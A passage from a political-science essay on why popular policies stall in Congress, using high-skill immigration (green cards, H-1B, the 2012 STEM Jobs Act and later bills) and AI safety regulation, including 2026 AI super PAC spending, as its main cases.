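The experiments also help explain why so many politicians endorse policies that they never fight for. In the first, legislators who only stated a position got ratings about as good as those who claimed an achievement. In the second, where the claims named a particular bill or sum of money, people rated the claimants as more effective, but only claims about local funding made people significantly more satisfied than stating a position did. Passing a bill can take years, and just stating a position seems to please voters almost as much.

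Some people do follow Congress closely, including donors, lobbyists, journalists and other members. Simas and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that these people may be the real audience for politicians' claims of credit. If so, a policy can still have a champion when its beneficiaries are organised enough to notice who helped them.

### Reforms that passed anyway

Congress sometimes passes reforms whose benefits are spread thinly across the public. It deregulated the airlines in 1978 despite the industry's opposition, and later set up a market in pollution permits to reduce acid rain. Gerber and Patashnik discuss both cases. They claim only that politicians invest less in solving problems than the gains to society would justify, so their argument allows for exceptions.

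This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a defender can explain any reform that passes by saying the sponsor expected plenty of credit, and any that fails by saying there was no credit to gain. A fair test has to measure the reward from voters separately from whether the reform passes. The disaster and credit-claiming studies come close to doing this, and both suggest that the reward is usually very small.

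### High-skill immigration and its corporate winners

High-skill immigration fits the theory well where voters are concerned. The gains arrive slowly and spread widely, and nobody can trace a pay rise to a green card issued ten years earlier. The immigrants, who gain the most, cannot vote in federal elections until they become citizens. In the Economic Innovation Group's poll, many supporters did not expect to benefit themselves, and backing the policy did little to help a hypothetical candidate. The policy is also easy to copy. Presidential candidates of both parties have proposed something like green cards for science graduates, so none of them could use the idea to stand out.

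However, the policy also has easily identified winners. Many employers that compete for H-1B visas are large companies with money and lobbyists. Gerber and Patashnik accept that interest groups can add to the rewards that voters offer. So if a lack of credit were the whole problem, employers should have been able to solve it by rewarding politicians who championed the policy.

There are two possible answers, though neither has direct evidence. One is that employers need workers more than they need the broader reform. An exemption for one industry, like the one Representative Lawler proposed for health care, helps only the employers who lobbied for it, while a higher green card cap also helps their competitors and makes it easier for their own foreign employees to leave. Companies may therefore reward politicians much more for protecting their access to H-1B workers than for raising the green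 card cap.

The other answer is that corporate support loses politicians votes. Voters already doubt employers' reasons for using the H-1B, so opponents can easily attack a politician who visibly helps technology companies hire from abroad. The companies' backing then increases both the sponsor's reward and the votes the sponsor could lose.

A lack of political credit is therefore a poor explanation for the failure to expand the H-1B program, which has rich supporters and determined opponents. It explains the failure to expand green cards better. When negotiators dropped the exemption from green card limits for science and technology graduates from the final law in 2022, few voters would have noticed, and no politician had much to lose by accepting the change.

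### AI accidents that never happen

AI safety rules are mostly preventive, and voters would find them harder to reward than levees. A law requiring developers to test their models for dangerous abilities might prevent a disaster, but its sponsor could never show voters the disaster it prevented. Floods are common enough for Healy and Malhotra to estimate what preparedness saves. Nobody can make such an estimate for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, so even an attentive voter would have to take the benefit on trust. Gerber and Patashnik, citing the judge Richard Posner, add that people, including politicians, find it hard to think sensibly about unlikely threats.

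A bad accident could make voters give politicians credit for prevention, at least for a while. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government spent heavily on airport security, which every passenger can see. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Californians approved borrowing $4.1 billion for their own flood defenses. But public concern can fade quickly. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern, although the two polls asked somewhat different questions.

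If this explanation is right, politicians should prefer AI measures that help people voters can see, such as compensation for someone a product has already harmed, over testing rules that protect people no one can identify. They may also be willing to fund research into AI risks as long as the researchers cannot tell companies what to do, which is roughly the arrangement Congress reached with doctors.

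## Second explanation: opponents care more and organise better

Politicians may ignore a policy because they would get little credit for it, but this explanation doesn't account for the policy's opponents. A minority can defeat a majority if its members care more about the issue or find it easier to act together.

### Why small groups often win

The economist Mancur Olson explained the advantage of small groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a rule would cost five companies $100 million each and save 100 million households $10 each. The households would gain $1 billion and the companies would lose $500 million, so the country would gain overall. But each company would have good reason to spend millions of dollars to stop the rule, while hardly any household would spend an afternoon supporting it.

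The households also have a free-rider problem. Each one gets the $10 if the rule passes, whether or not it helped, and one letter or donation almost never decides the outcome. So each household can sensibly leave the work to the others. But the five companies can see which of them isn't paying, and one may stand to lose so much that it would fund the whole campaign alone.

Olson thought large groups could organise if they gave members something outsiders could not get, such as insurance or a professional journal. Lobbying then became a by-product of an organisation people had joined for other reasons. People whose wages rose slightly because of an immigrant's invention have no such association of their own.

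Employers can also free-ride on each other's lobbying, so they have another reason to seek exemptions for their own industries rather than a higher green card cap.

### Wilson's table of costs and benefits

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by who gains and who loses, most famously in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). The examples in italics below are new.

| | A few bear the costs | Many share the costs |
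|---|---|---|
| **A few get the benefits** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight | Client politics: the beneficiaries usually win quietly. *More high-skill green cards; federal preemption of state AI laws* |
| **Many share the benefits** | Entrepreneurial politics: the policy needs someone to rouse the public. *Mandatory safety testing of advanced AI models* | Majoritarian politics: the result depends on what most people want |

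Mandatory testing would burden a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and benefit everyone. Wilson thought laws like this could pass if a skilled advocate roused the public, often after a scandal. The standard example is the 1966 car safety law, which followed Ralph Nader's campaign against car makers. Preemption has the opposite structure, because developers would get a single set of rules and residents of many states would each lose some protection.

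Green cards are harder to classify. The whole country probably gains a little from them, but employers and the immigrants themselves gain the most. The costs are spread thinly across graduates in competing occupations, few of whom belong to unions. If this pattern makes green cards a case of client politics, employers should have won long ago.

One reason they haven't is that the table works best for material gains and losses. Many people who oppose immigration vote on the issue even though they don't expect to lose a job to an immigrant.

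### How much more opponents of immigration care

An intensity gap is a difference between opponents and supporters in how much an issue matters to their vote. The political scientist Alexander Kustov has studied this gap on immigration by comparing people who want less of it with people who want more. He mainly used long-running academic election surveys in the United States and Britain, which ask people to name the most important problem or issue facing the country.

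| Survey | Named immigration, among those who want less | Named immigration, among those who want more | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2012 | 4% | 2% | 2.0 |
| US, 2016 | 27% | 16% | 1.7 |
| US, 2020 | 17% | 12% | 1.4 |
| Britain, 2005 | 27% | 7% | 3.9 |
| Britain, 2015 | 48% | 6% | 8.0 |
| Britain, 2017 | 23% | 2% | 11.5 |

People who dislike immigration are more likely to call it a "problem", so a question using that word could by itself make opponents seem to care more. Kustov checked surveys that asked how strongly people felt about immigration or how important it was to them personally. The gap between opponents and supporters remained, and how closely people follow politics in general did not explain it.

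Caring more does not guarantee success. Kustov points to gun control, where Americans who want stricter laws are more likely than their opponents to call the issue important but have often failed to get them.

The intensity gap can also change. Kustov's *Beyond Changing Minds*, a later US survey experiment with 3,450 people, tested arguments about the national benefits of expanding legal immigration and the harms of not doing so. The arguments made people more favorable to immigration and more likely to treat it as a priority. That is encouraging for advocates, though it is much easier to say in a survey that an issue matters than to vote on it.

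### When 18% can outweigh 74%

In the Economic Innovation Group's poll, 74% of voters favored more high-skill immigration and 18% opposed it. Only people who would change their vote over the issue put pressure on a politician. Opponents supply more of those votes when:

**18 × share of opponents who vote on it > 74 × share of supporters who vote on it**

Supporters outnumber opponents by 74% to 18%, or about 4.1 to 1, so opponents outweigh supporters once they are more than about four times as likely to vote on the issue. For example, if 3% of supporters voted on the issue, they would make up 2.2% of the electorate, and just over 12% of opponents would match them.

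The American gap is much smaller. With the 2020 shares from Kustov's comparison, the supporters who care most would make up about 8.9% of voters and the opponents who care most would make up about 3.1%, so supporters should win easily. On these numbers, the intensity gap can help explain the deadlock over immigration in general, but not over high-skill immigration.

Opponents would need less of an advantage if some of the 74% would oppose an actual bill. The Institute for Progress cites one poll in which 31% of Americans wanted less immigration, and another in which 63% of those who wanted fewer immigrants or none still supported high-skill immigration. These figures suggest that about 20% of the public supports high-skill immigration but wants lower immigration overall. If all of them opposed a bill because it raised the total, support would fall to 54% and opposition would rise to 38%.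 Opponents would then need to be only 1.4 times as likely as supporters to vote on the issue, which is about the gap in the 2020 survey.

This estimate is rough because it combines polls from different years, and some of those people would surely stay in favor. But it shows how an idea with 56 points more support than opposition could face as much opposition as support once it is a bill.

Primaries give opponents even more influence. The Institute for Progress says that many Republican politicians campaign on restricting immigration because opponents are willing to vote on the issue in Republican primaries. A Republican in a safe seat is much more likely to lose a low-turnout primary than the general election, and so has less reason to worry about general election voters, most of whom favour high-skill immigration.

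### What immigration lobbying buys

Lobbying does seem to get employers more visas. Facchini, Mayda and Mishra (2011), in *Do interest groups affect US immigration policy?*, compared about 120 US industries from 2001 to 2005. For each industry, they calculated work visas and companies' spending on immigration lobbying, both per native worker, and the share of native workers in a union. Industries that spent 10% more on lobbying received 3.1–5.0% more visas. Industries where union membership was one percentage point higher received 2.6–5.6% fewer.

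The visas could have caused the lobbying, since an industry that employs many foreigners has more reason to care about immigration policy. Facchini and colleagues tried to rule this out by using the lobbying spending of companies in the same industry that never listed immigration as an issue, which should reflect how politically organised the industry is rather than how much it wants visas. The result held, but industries full of large companies may tend both to lobby about everything and to hire abroad. The researchers allowed for each industry's output and capital, which reduces this worry but does not remove it.

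The estimates describe how industries divide the visas, not whether Congress changes the law. Where lobbying did produce new rules, they were often narrow. Universities and government research laboratories won a permanent exemption from the H-1B cap starting in 2000. In 2005 Maryland's seafood companies, which had received none of that year's visas for seasonal workers, lobbied Senator Barbara Mikulski. Her last-minute amendment to a tsunami relief bill created a similar visa with no quota. These cases are examples of client politics, and they support the idea that employers prefer exemptions for themselves to broader reform.

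Technology companies are rich and well organised, but since 1990 they have won only a small lasting increase in H-1B visas and no lasting increase in green cards. Congress raised the H-1B cap to 195,000 for three years in the early 2000s, then let it fall back to 65,000 and added 20,000 places for workers with advanced US degrees.

Part of the explanation may be that companies have not lobbied very hard on immigration. US interest groups spent about $4 billion on lobbying in the 2003–04 election cycle, and Facchini and colleagues estimate that only $33 million of it, less than 1%, went on immigration. Only 481 of the 12,376 companies and associations in their data listed immigration as an issue from 2001 to 2005. These figures are old, and the spending estimate depends on the assumption that each company divided its spending equally among the issues it listed. But that assumption would have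 to be badly wrong for immigration to have been a major priority for business as a whole.

The opponents can also supply a bloc of primary voters, which a company cannot do and cannot easily offset by paying for advertisements. And the opponents only need to stop a bill once, in committee or on the Senate floor, while its supporters have to win at every stage.

### The two sides of the AI money

In AI policy, wealthy donors fund both sides. Most of their election money goes through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts but cannot coordinate that spending with candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describe two rival networks, each with one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

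| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation and one national standard | Stronger AI safeguards |
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, venture capitalists; Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and people connected with it |
| Known gifts | $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz; $25 million from the Brockmans | $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; millions from Anthropic to a linked nonprofit |

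AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to a tracker that Sataua cites. That figure covers both networks and at least one smaller group that promotes data centers. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, by Sledge's count of federal records.

Each group's total is less certain. Stan's (2026) *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* reports that Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million and finished the cycle with just over $20 million. That implies it spent just under $80 million, if it had the full amount at the start. Some of that must have gone on things other than congressional races, because the tracker's total is about the same size and also includes Public First's spending. Public First's largest known expense was $13 million to $15 million, depending on the count,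 on a single House primary.

Donors gave much more than the super PACs spent on candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts gifts from AI companies and their leaders at over $180 million, including money for groups that do not disclose their donors. Some of this money was not meant for campaigns. Anthropic, for example, gave to the nonprofit linked to Public First on the condition that the money not be spent on elections.

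Super PAC totals also leave out lobbying, which may matter more. *Lobbying expenditures on migration* (Facchini, Mayda and Mishra, 2015) found that industries' campaign contributions were a poor guide to how much they lobbied on immigration. The same could easily be true of AI.

### The industry's case for a single national standard

Leading the Future says that it supports regulating AI but that Congress should take the lead (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). The main argument for this is that state rules can conflict. A developer usually offers the same model in all fifty states. If states have different rules on testing, reporting and liability, the developer must either build different versions or follow the strictest rules everywhere. Following the strictest rules everywhere lets one state legislature set policy for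 the whole country.

People who want light regulation also argue that compliance costs favor big companies. Developers of every size need lawyers, auditors and documentation, so compliance takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Finally, they say that the United States is competing with China, and that rules that delay American models will give customers and military advantages to Chinese developers who do not face the same rules.

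The argument about conflicting rules is strong, but it supports a single national standard, however strict. The cost argument is weaker against laws that apply only to the largest developers, as New York's law on frontier models does. Competition with China matters more for some rules than for others. Publishing a safety plan might barely delay a release, while waiting for a government license could delay it by months.

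### The primary in New York's 12th District

The networks' biggest fight was the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assembly member, had co-written New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Brown and colleagues report that Bores complained the attack would deter other legislators from trying to regulate AI, and that groups partly funded by Anthropic then came to his defense. Sataua puts Public First's spending in support of him at about $15 million. Sledge gives a total of $21.3 million for the two networks, which implies that Public First spent about $13 million. Outside groups of all kinds spent more than $40 million on the race, making it the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

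Bores lost to another assembly member, Micah Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear victory for Leading the Future, which had spent $8.1 million. Public First outspent Leading the Future, but its candidate still lost. The AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *The Flood* that Lasher was the presumptive nominee from the start, in which case the money may have changed very little.

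The general election is also a poor test of what the money can do. Leading the Future's Republican arm and a group that promotes data centers spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. In Florida's 25th District, Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Public First backed the Republican, and the Democrat won. Stan reports that most of the Republicans either network supported in the closest races lost. But Republicans lost both chambers that night, so many of those candidates would probably have lost anyway.

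High success rates are no more informative. Leading the Future spent most of its general election money in safe seats. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, has used the same approach and reported backing the winner in about 92% of its races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 of the safe races but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

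White thinks these groups get much of their power from legislators' fear of them. If so, a super PAC can be powerful without winning many elections, as long as members of Congress believe that supporting a particular bill could bring millions of dollars in attack ads. The fight over Bores gave them a reason to believe this.

### How far the immigration pattern carries over

Most of the business money in high-skill immigration supports expansion, while the most committed voters oppose it. AI safety rules have organised donors both for and against them, which moves mandatory testing from entrepreneurial politics toward interest-group politics. A network like Public First can reward politicians for work that voters would never notice, which partly solves the credit problem. Supporters of more green cards have no comparable network, because the employers who could fund one mostly want visas for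 their own workers.

But Public First's support is narrow. Much of its money comes from people close to Anthropic and from the company itself, a frontier developer whose models the rules would cover. Opponents can describe the network as one company's attempt to write the rules for its rivals. They would find it much harder to dismiss a lobby with millions of members who vote. The network could also shrink quickly if a few donors lost interest.

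Spending by both sides may also scare politicians away from AI. Leicht says that congressional leaders have encouraged members not to take a position on it, and that some candidates now refuse to engage with it. He names none of them, so this is one insider's impression, but it is plausible because a member with no strong views on AI can avoid both networks' attack ads by saying nothing.

Groups that favor safety rules can also block a bill that contains them. In 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft bill that would turn the toughest state laws on frontier AI into federal law and strengthen CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. In return, it would preempt many state laws on AI development. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, ran ads against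 Trahan that attacked preemption. By Leicht's account, the ads did not mention the safety provisions.

The group's strategy was defensible, since public concern about AI was growing and a better deal might have come later. Leicht, who liked the draft, doubts it would have passed even without the group's attack. But the group wants AI safety rules and attacked a legislator who was trying to write some, whereas the people who block bills to expand immigration want less immigration.

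## Third explanation: each party wants a version the other rejects

A bill can fail even when both parties share its goal. Any bill to admit more high-skill immigrants must either raise total immigration, which many Republicans reject, or cut other categories of immigrants, which many Democrats reject.

### Expanding bills and zero-sum bills

In *The Political Economy of High-Skilled Immigration*, the political scientist Rena Sung classified 86 House bills on the subject from the nine Congresses that convened between 2003 and 2019. Expanding bills admit more high-skill immigrants and so raise total immigration. Zero-sum bills admit more of them by cutting other categories, such as relatives of citizens or winners of the diversity visa lottery, which gives green cards to people from countries that send few immigrants. The rest were restrictive, and most of them would have tightened the H-1B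 program.

Zero-sum bills became much more common, as a count of the bills in Sung's list shows.

| Congresses meeting in | Expanding bills | Zero-sum bills | Zero-sum share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2008 | 17 | 1 | 6% |
| 2009–2014 | 16 | 7 | 30% |
| 2015–2020 | 14 | 10 | 42% |

Members introduced nearly as many expanding bills at the end of the period as at the start. The zero-sum share rose mainly because members started introducing zero-sum bills as well.

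Sung then recorded which House members sponsored or cosponsored each bill, and estimated how the odds of doing so depended on a member's party and on local employers' demand for foreign workers. She measured demand by the number of workers that companies in the district asked the Labor Department for permission to hire on capped H-1B visas. Companies can file any number of these requests, so the total reflects how many workers they want, not how many they get. She also controlled for each district's income, unemployment, science graduates, immigrant population and corporate lobbying.

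In a district with average demand, a Republican's odds of sponsoring a zero-sum bill were about 23 times a Democrat's. For expanding bills, a Republican's odds were only about 28% lower than a Democrat's. Many Republicans were willing to sponsor an expanding bill, but hardly any Democrats would support a zero-sum one.

Democrats were also more likely to sponsor bills to expand immigration when companies in their districts wanted more foreign workers, while this demand made little difference to Republicans. *The dynamics of constituency representation on immigration policy in the US house* (2024) similarly reports that Democrats who represented more immigrants were more active on immigration policy, but Republicans who did so were not.

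The evidence of a party gap is stronger for zero-sum bills than for expanding ones. When Sung compared each district with itself over time, the party gap over expanding bills disappeared in districts with average demand, but the gap over zero-sum bills stayed almost as large.

Her categories also involve judgment. She counts the Fairness for High-Skilled Immigrants Act as expanding, although it would mainly have changed which countries' workers got existing employment-based green cards. The 2019 version had 311 cosponsors, about a sixth of all sponsorships in her data, so this choice could noticeably affect her results for expanding bills. She also counts a 2013 Republican bill as expanding, although it would have abolished the diversity lottery.

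Finally, the study shows which bills members would endorse but not which they would fight for. Sung's website still listed the study as a working paper in March 2026.

### How the status quo can beat two more popular options

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each party values 50,000 more high-skill immigrants at +1. Under a zero-sum bill, 50,000 other people would lose their places, which Democrats value at -2. Republicans dislike any increase in total immigration, and they value an increase of 50,000 at -2.

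| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding bill: 50,000 more skilled immigrants | +1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Zero-sum bill: 50,000 more skilled, 50,000 fewer others | 1 − 2 = −1 | +1 |
| Status quo | 0 | 0 |

Both parties want more high-skill immigrants, and each can name a bill it prefers to current law. But each would rather keep current law than accept the other's bill. If each party can block legislation, through the Senate's 60-vote rule or a presidential veto, current law stays in place.

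The obvious compromise is to cut fewer of the other immigrants, say only 25,000. Each party then gains 1 and loses 1, so neither has any reason to pursue it. But if each party's objection were worth 1.5 instead of 2, the same compromise would leave each 0.25 better off.

More generally, let *d* be the cost to Democrats of cutting all 50,000, and *r* the cost to Republicans of raising the total by 50,000. If the bill cuts a share *c* of the 50,000, Democrats gain when 1 − *dc* is above zero, and Republicans gain when 1 − *r*(1 − *c*) is. Some value of *c* satisfies both conditions only if:

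**1/d + 1/r > 1**

Parties with different favorite bills will deadlock in this way only if at least one of them cares a great deal about the side effects, compared with how much it wants the skilled immigrants. That seems plausible for high-skill immigration, because voters in both parties favor it but few treat it as a top priority.

The example treats each party as one person with fixed opinions and leaves out anything else a party could offer in exchange. Both simplifications matter in the real cases.

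### The STEM Jobs Act of 2012

In 2012 Republicans controlled the House, while Democrats held the Senate and the presidency. Lamar Smith, the Texas Republican who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, proposed a bill to provide up to 55,000 green cards for foreigners with advanced degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) from US universities. It would also have abolished the diversity lottery, which had the same number of places.

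Senator Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, tried and failed to negotiate a compromise with Smith. According to Associated Press' *House bill to increase high-tech visas defeated* (2012), he then introduced a rival bill that added STEM visas without cutting any others, so each party had its own version.

House Republican leaders first brought up Smith's bill on September 20 under the fast procedure, which allows no amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. The House voted 257 to 158 in favor, 20 votes short of two-thirds. The House Judiciary Committee's press release that day, *Smith on STEM Jobs Act Vote* (2012), was subtitled "Democrats Vote Against Jobs and Economy".

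On November 30 the leaders tried again under rules that required only a simple majority. Members could not offer ordinary amendments, but the minority had one last chance to propose changes, through a motion to recommit. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, used it to offer a version that kept the lottery. The House therefore voted on both an expanding bill and a zero-sum bill in the same session.

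| | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Lofgren's version, with no cuts to other visas | 157 | 231 |
| Smith's version, abolishing the lottery | 245 | 139 |

*House votes down motion to increase foreign workers with no visa offsets*, from NumbersUSA, a group that wants less immigration, reports that every Republican who voted opposed Lofgren's version. The vote probably exaggerates their dislike of it, because members of the majority party nearly always vote against such motions. Smith's version passed with 27 Democrats in favor, but most Democrats voted against it.

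The American Institute of Physics' *STEM Visa Bill Passes House; Stopped in Senate* quotes at length from the debate, in which both sides said they agreed on the goal. Representative John Conyers, a Michigan Democrat, called ending the lottery a "poison pill" in a bill his party otherwise agreed with. He said Africans usually made up half of the lottery's beneficiaries. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, replied that lottery winners came "for no reason other than they asked", while highly educated immigrants created jobs.

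Lofgren also argued that the trade was less even than it looked. She said US universities produced only about 30,000 qualifying foreign graduates a year, so at least 25,000 of the new green cards would go unused, and the bill stopped anyone else in the queue from getting them. If she was right, the bill would have reduced total immigration, and a Democrat could have opposed it and still accepted a fairer trade.

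Democrats objected when Senate Republicans asked to bring the bill to the floor. The White House also opposed the bill, though it said it wanted more STEM graduates to stay. Both parties said they wanted the green cards the bill would have provided, but it died a few weeks later.

Republicans have not always agreed on the zero-sum version either. In June 2018, when they controlled both chambers and the presidency, the House rejected two bills that Sung classifies as zero-sum. Both bills covered much more than skilled immigration, so the votes are a poor test of what Republicans thought of the trade itself.

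### The comprehensive bill of 2013

Seven months after the fight over the lottery, the Senate voted 68 to 32 for a much larger bill that abolished it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Immigration Reform in the 113th Congress* (2013), the bill also exempted immigrants with advanced STEM degrees from the green card limits, ended the per-country limits on employment-based green cards and raised the H-1B cap. It let most unauthorized immigrants work toward permanent residence and provided about $45 billion for border enforcement.

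In 2012, Senate Democrats had refused to give up the lottery in exchange for STEM green cards, but they gave it up for this package. A bill that trades across several issues can therefore break a deadlock that a narrower bill can't. The concession was easier because the package would have greatly increased immigration overall. The Congressional Budget Office projected that the package would lead to 9.6 million more permanent residents in its first decade.

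Some Democrats deliberately kept the high-skill provisions tied to the rest. Robert Atkinson, who ran a technology policy think tank, explained in Washington Monthly that passing a high-skill bill alone would reduce the pressure on Congress to deal with unauthorized immigrants. Representative Luis Gutierrez, an Illinois Democrat, openly defended the link. *Silicon Valley talent dream tied to immigrant hopes* (Chapman, 2013) quotes him telling technology companies that they could win their visas only by fighting for a "top-to-bottom overhaul".

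House Republicans preferred separate bills. On June 27, the day the Senate voted, the House Judiciary Committee approved the SKILLS Visa Act, which would have raised the limit on employment-based green cards from 140,000 to as many as 235,000 and ended the diversity lottery. The vote was 20 to 14, according to the American Immigration Lawyers Association's *H.R. 2131* (2013). Every Democrat on the committee and one Republican, Steve King of Iowa, voted no. All 22 cosponsors were Republicans, according to ProPublica's *H.R.2131*. John Conyers, a Democrat on the committee, complained that Republicans kept bringing up stand-alone bills, according to the committee Democrats' *Conyers Calls on Judiciary Republicans to Abandon Partisan, Piecemeal Approach* (2013).

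Neither side's bill went further. Speaker John Boehner had assured House Republicans that no immigration bill would pass unless most of them supported it, according to *House GOP*, a news story reposted by El Colegio de la Frontera Norte. In November he said the House would never negotiate over the Senate's version, according to PBS's *Boehner says House won't hold formal talks on immigration bill*.

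This case fits the explanation less well than the STEM Jobs Act does. The parties disagreed at least as much about what else to pass, and in what order, as about the high-skill provisions themselves. Democrats treated high-skill visas as something to trade because Republicans and employers wanted them. That may have been good strategy, but it made the visas depend on a deal over unauthorized immigrants, which was much harder to reach.

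### The Fairness for High-Skilled Immigrants Act of 2019–2020

The Fairness for High-Skilled Immigrants Act largely avoided the argument over total immigration. It would have ended the 7% per-country limit on employment-based green cards and raised the limit on family-based ones to 15%. Blumenthal (2021) reports in *The Fairness for High-Skilled Immigrants Act* that Indians made up about three quarters of the employment-based queue under the 7% limit. More than 700,000 Indians were waiting in the two main categories in March 2020, and only 10,146 had received green cards in those categories the year before.

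The Fairness for High-Skilled Immigrants Act of 2019 had far more support from both parties than the other bills. It had 203 Democratic and 108 Republican cosponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics, and the House passed it by 365 to 65 in July 2019.

But shortening the wait for Indians would have lengthened it for workers from other countries. Irish-American groups, among others, feared that workers from India and China would get most of the green cards. The bill replaced one zero-sum trade with another, whose losers came from many countries and were not among either party's core supporters.

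In the Senate, Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent. AILA's *S. 386* records that David Perdue, a Georgia Republican, objected in September 2019 and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, objected in October. Durbin wanted to shorten the queue by adding green cards.

Lee made deals with the objectors, including Grassley and Rand Paul of Kentucky. The last holdout, Rick Scott of Florida, dropped his objection in December 2020, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The Hindu American Foundation's *HAF hails historic Green Card reform bill passing in Senate* (2020) says Lee succeeded on his fifth attempt.

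By then, controversial additions to the bill included a yearly limit on how many H-1B holders could become permanent residents and a bar on people affiliated with the Chinese Communist Party, according to the law firm Miller Mayer (2020). Lofgren, who had sponsored the House bill, said the Senate's terms would "most likely make matters worse, not better", in a statement quoted by the Center for Immigration Studies (2020). Both chambers had to pass the same text, and Siskind Susser's *Siskind Summary* (2020) noted that they would probably adjourn in two weeks. They never agreed on a text, and the bill expired when that Congress ended.

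Party conflict explains little of this failure, because a Democrat and a Republican led the effort and members of both parties objected to it. The delay came mainly because Lee had to use a procedure that let any senator block the bill, since nobody set aside floor time for an ordinary vote. Senate leaders could surely have found a few days for a bill that won 365 votes in the House if they had cared enough.

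The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) counted 309 immigration bills that members of the two parties introduced together between 2015 and 2024, and few succeeded. Members of the two parties can often agree on a text, so their disagreements cannot fully explain why so little passes.

### Why a party might block a bill it likes

A party may also reject a bill because the other party would get the credit. The political scientist Frances Lee argues that much of politics in a two-party system is a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Voters who credit the president's party for a popular law may keep that party in power, where it can pass laws the other party hates. Lee's 2016 book *Insecure Majorities* argues that parties worry more about this when either could win the next election, since the minority then gains more from emphasizing its differences with the majority than from helping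 to govern.

Votes in Congress do not easily show whether a party opposes a bill because it dislikes the bill or because it wants to deny its rivals a win. In *Partisan Obstruction in Antimajoritarian Institutions*, Broockman and Butler therefore ran experiments on elected officials from towns and cities across the United States.

In one experiment, 621 officials read about a plan to introduce a local gas tax and lower the sales tax, or to do the reverse. The researchers randomly varied which party proposed it. Officials gave the plan a 39% chance of being right for the city when their own party proposed it and 26% when the other party did. This 13-point gap was about as large as the effect of reversing the plan.

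In the other experiment, officials read about a council that had long supported a tax plan, which a new mayor from the opposing party then adopted as his own. About 65% of residents in the story favored the plan. Some officials read that the council passed it, and others read that the council blocked it. Those who read that the council blocked it thought the mayor was 6.6 points less likely to gain popularity and the councilors were 6.6 points more likely to face a difficult primary. The two groups' estimates of the mayor's chances of re-election showed no clear difference.

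The officials made hypothetical decisions about local taxes, and only a fifth of those invited to take the survey responded. The results show that politicians see a reason to obstruct, but not that anyone blocked an immigration bill for that reason.

The STEM Jobs Act is at least consistent with it. Republican leaders held the September vote under a two-thirds rule just before an election, which gave them a list of Democrats who had voted against a popular idea. The committee immediately used that list in a press release. After the election, in which Hispanic voters had strongly rejected Republicans, Democrats had a reason to keep Republicans from passing the bill. Both sides also had sincere objections to the other's version, and no record shows which reasons mattered more.

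### The party label on AI safety

Legislators who know little about a technical subject have more reason to judge a proposal by its sponsor, as the city officials did with the gas tax. This should worry supporters of AI safety rules. In his 2025 essay *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht argues that Republicans already saw such rules as tech regulation from the Biden years. He thinks relabeling safety as "security" would not fool them, because their staff could quickly look up who had supported earlier bills.

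Leicht thought safety's link to the Democrats was strong enough to bring Republican retaliation but too weak to put safety on the Democrats' own agenda. He pointed out that no prominent Democrat had campaigned on AI regulation, and that few objected when Vice President JD Vance rejected the emphasis on safety at a summit in Paris. He saw little hope that Democrats would make AI safety a priority in 2026 or 2028.

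If Leicht was right, AI safety was worse off than high-skill immigration was in 2012, when each party had a version it was willing to vote for. A policy firmly identified with one party can pass when that party wins. Without a party behind it, a policy can sometimes pass quietly with votes from both, but he argued that this works only for measures that require little money and lose politicians little support.

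By late 2026 AI safety was less closely associated with Democrats. The draft bill that paired federal safety rules with preemption of state laws had a Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, and Public First backed candidates from both parties. Republican attempts to block state AI laws fit Leicht's account, but the industry's wish for a single national standard could explain them just as well.

Leicht's claim about the Democratic agenda had also weakened, though not as much. The Manhattan primary suggests that some Democrats now think the issue can win votes, but it was a contest for one very safe seat, so it is weak evidence about the national party.

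Democratic leaders will have to make a clearer choice once they run the committees in January 2027. Giving committee time to mandatory testing would show that it is a Democratic priority, but could also make Republicans more likely to see it as a Democratic idea, unless a Republican co-sponsors the bill.

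## Fourth explanation: the experts agree on less than it seems

Even a legislator who ignored party and lobbyists and followed the experts would have to choose a specific bill, and experts may not agree on its details. Almost all economists expect more skilled immigrants to raise income per person. But a bill must also specify who qualifies, what employers must pay, how long workers can stay and how easily they can change jobs.

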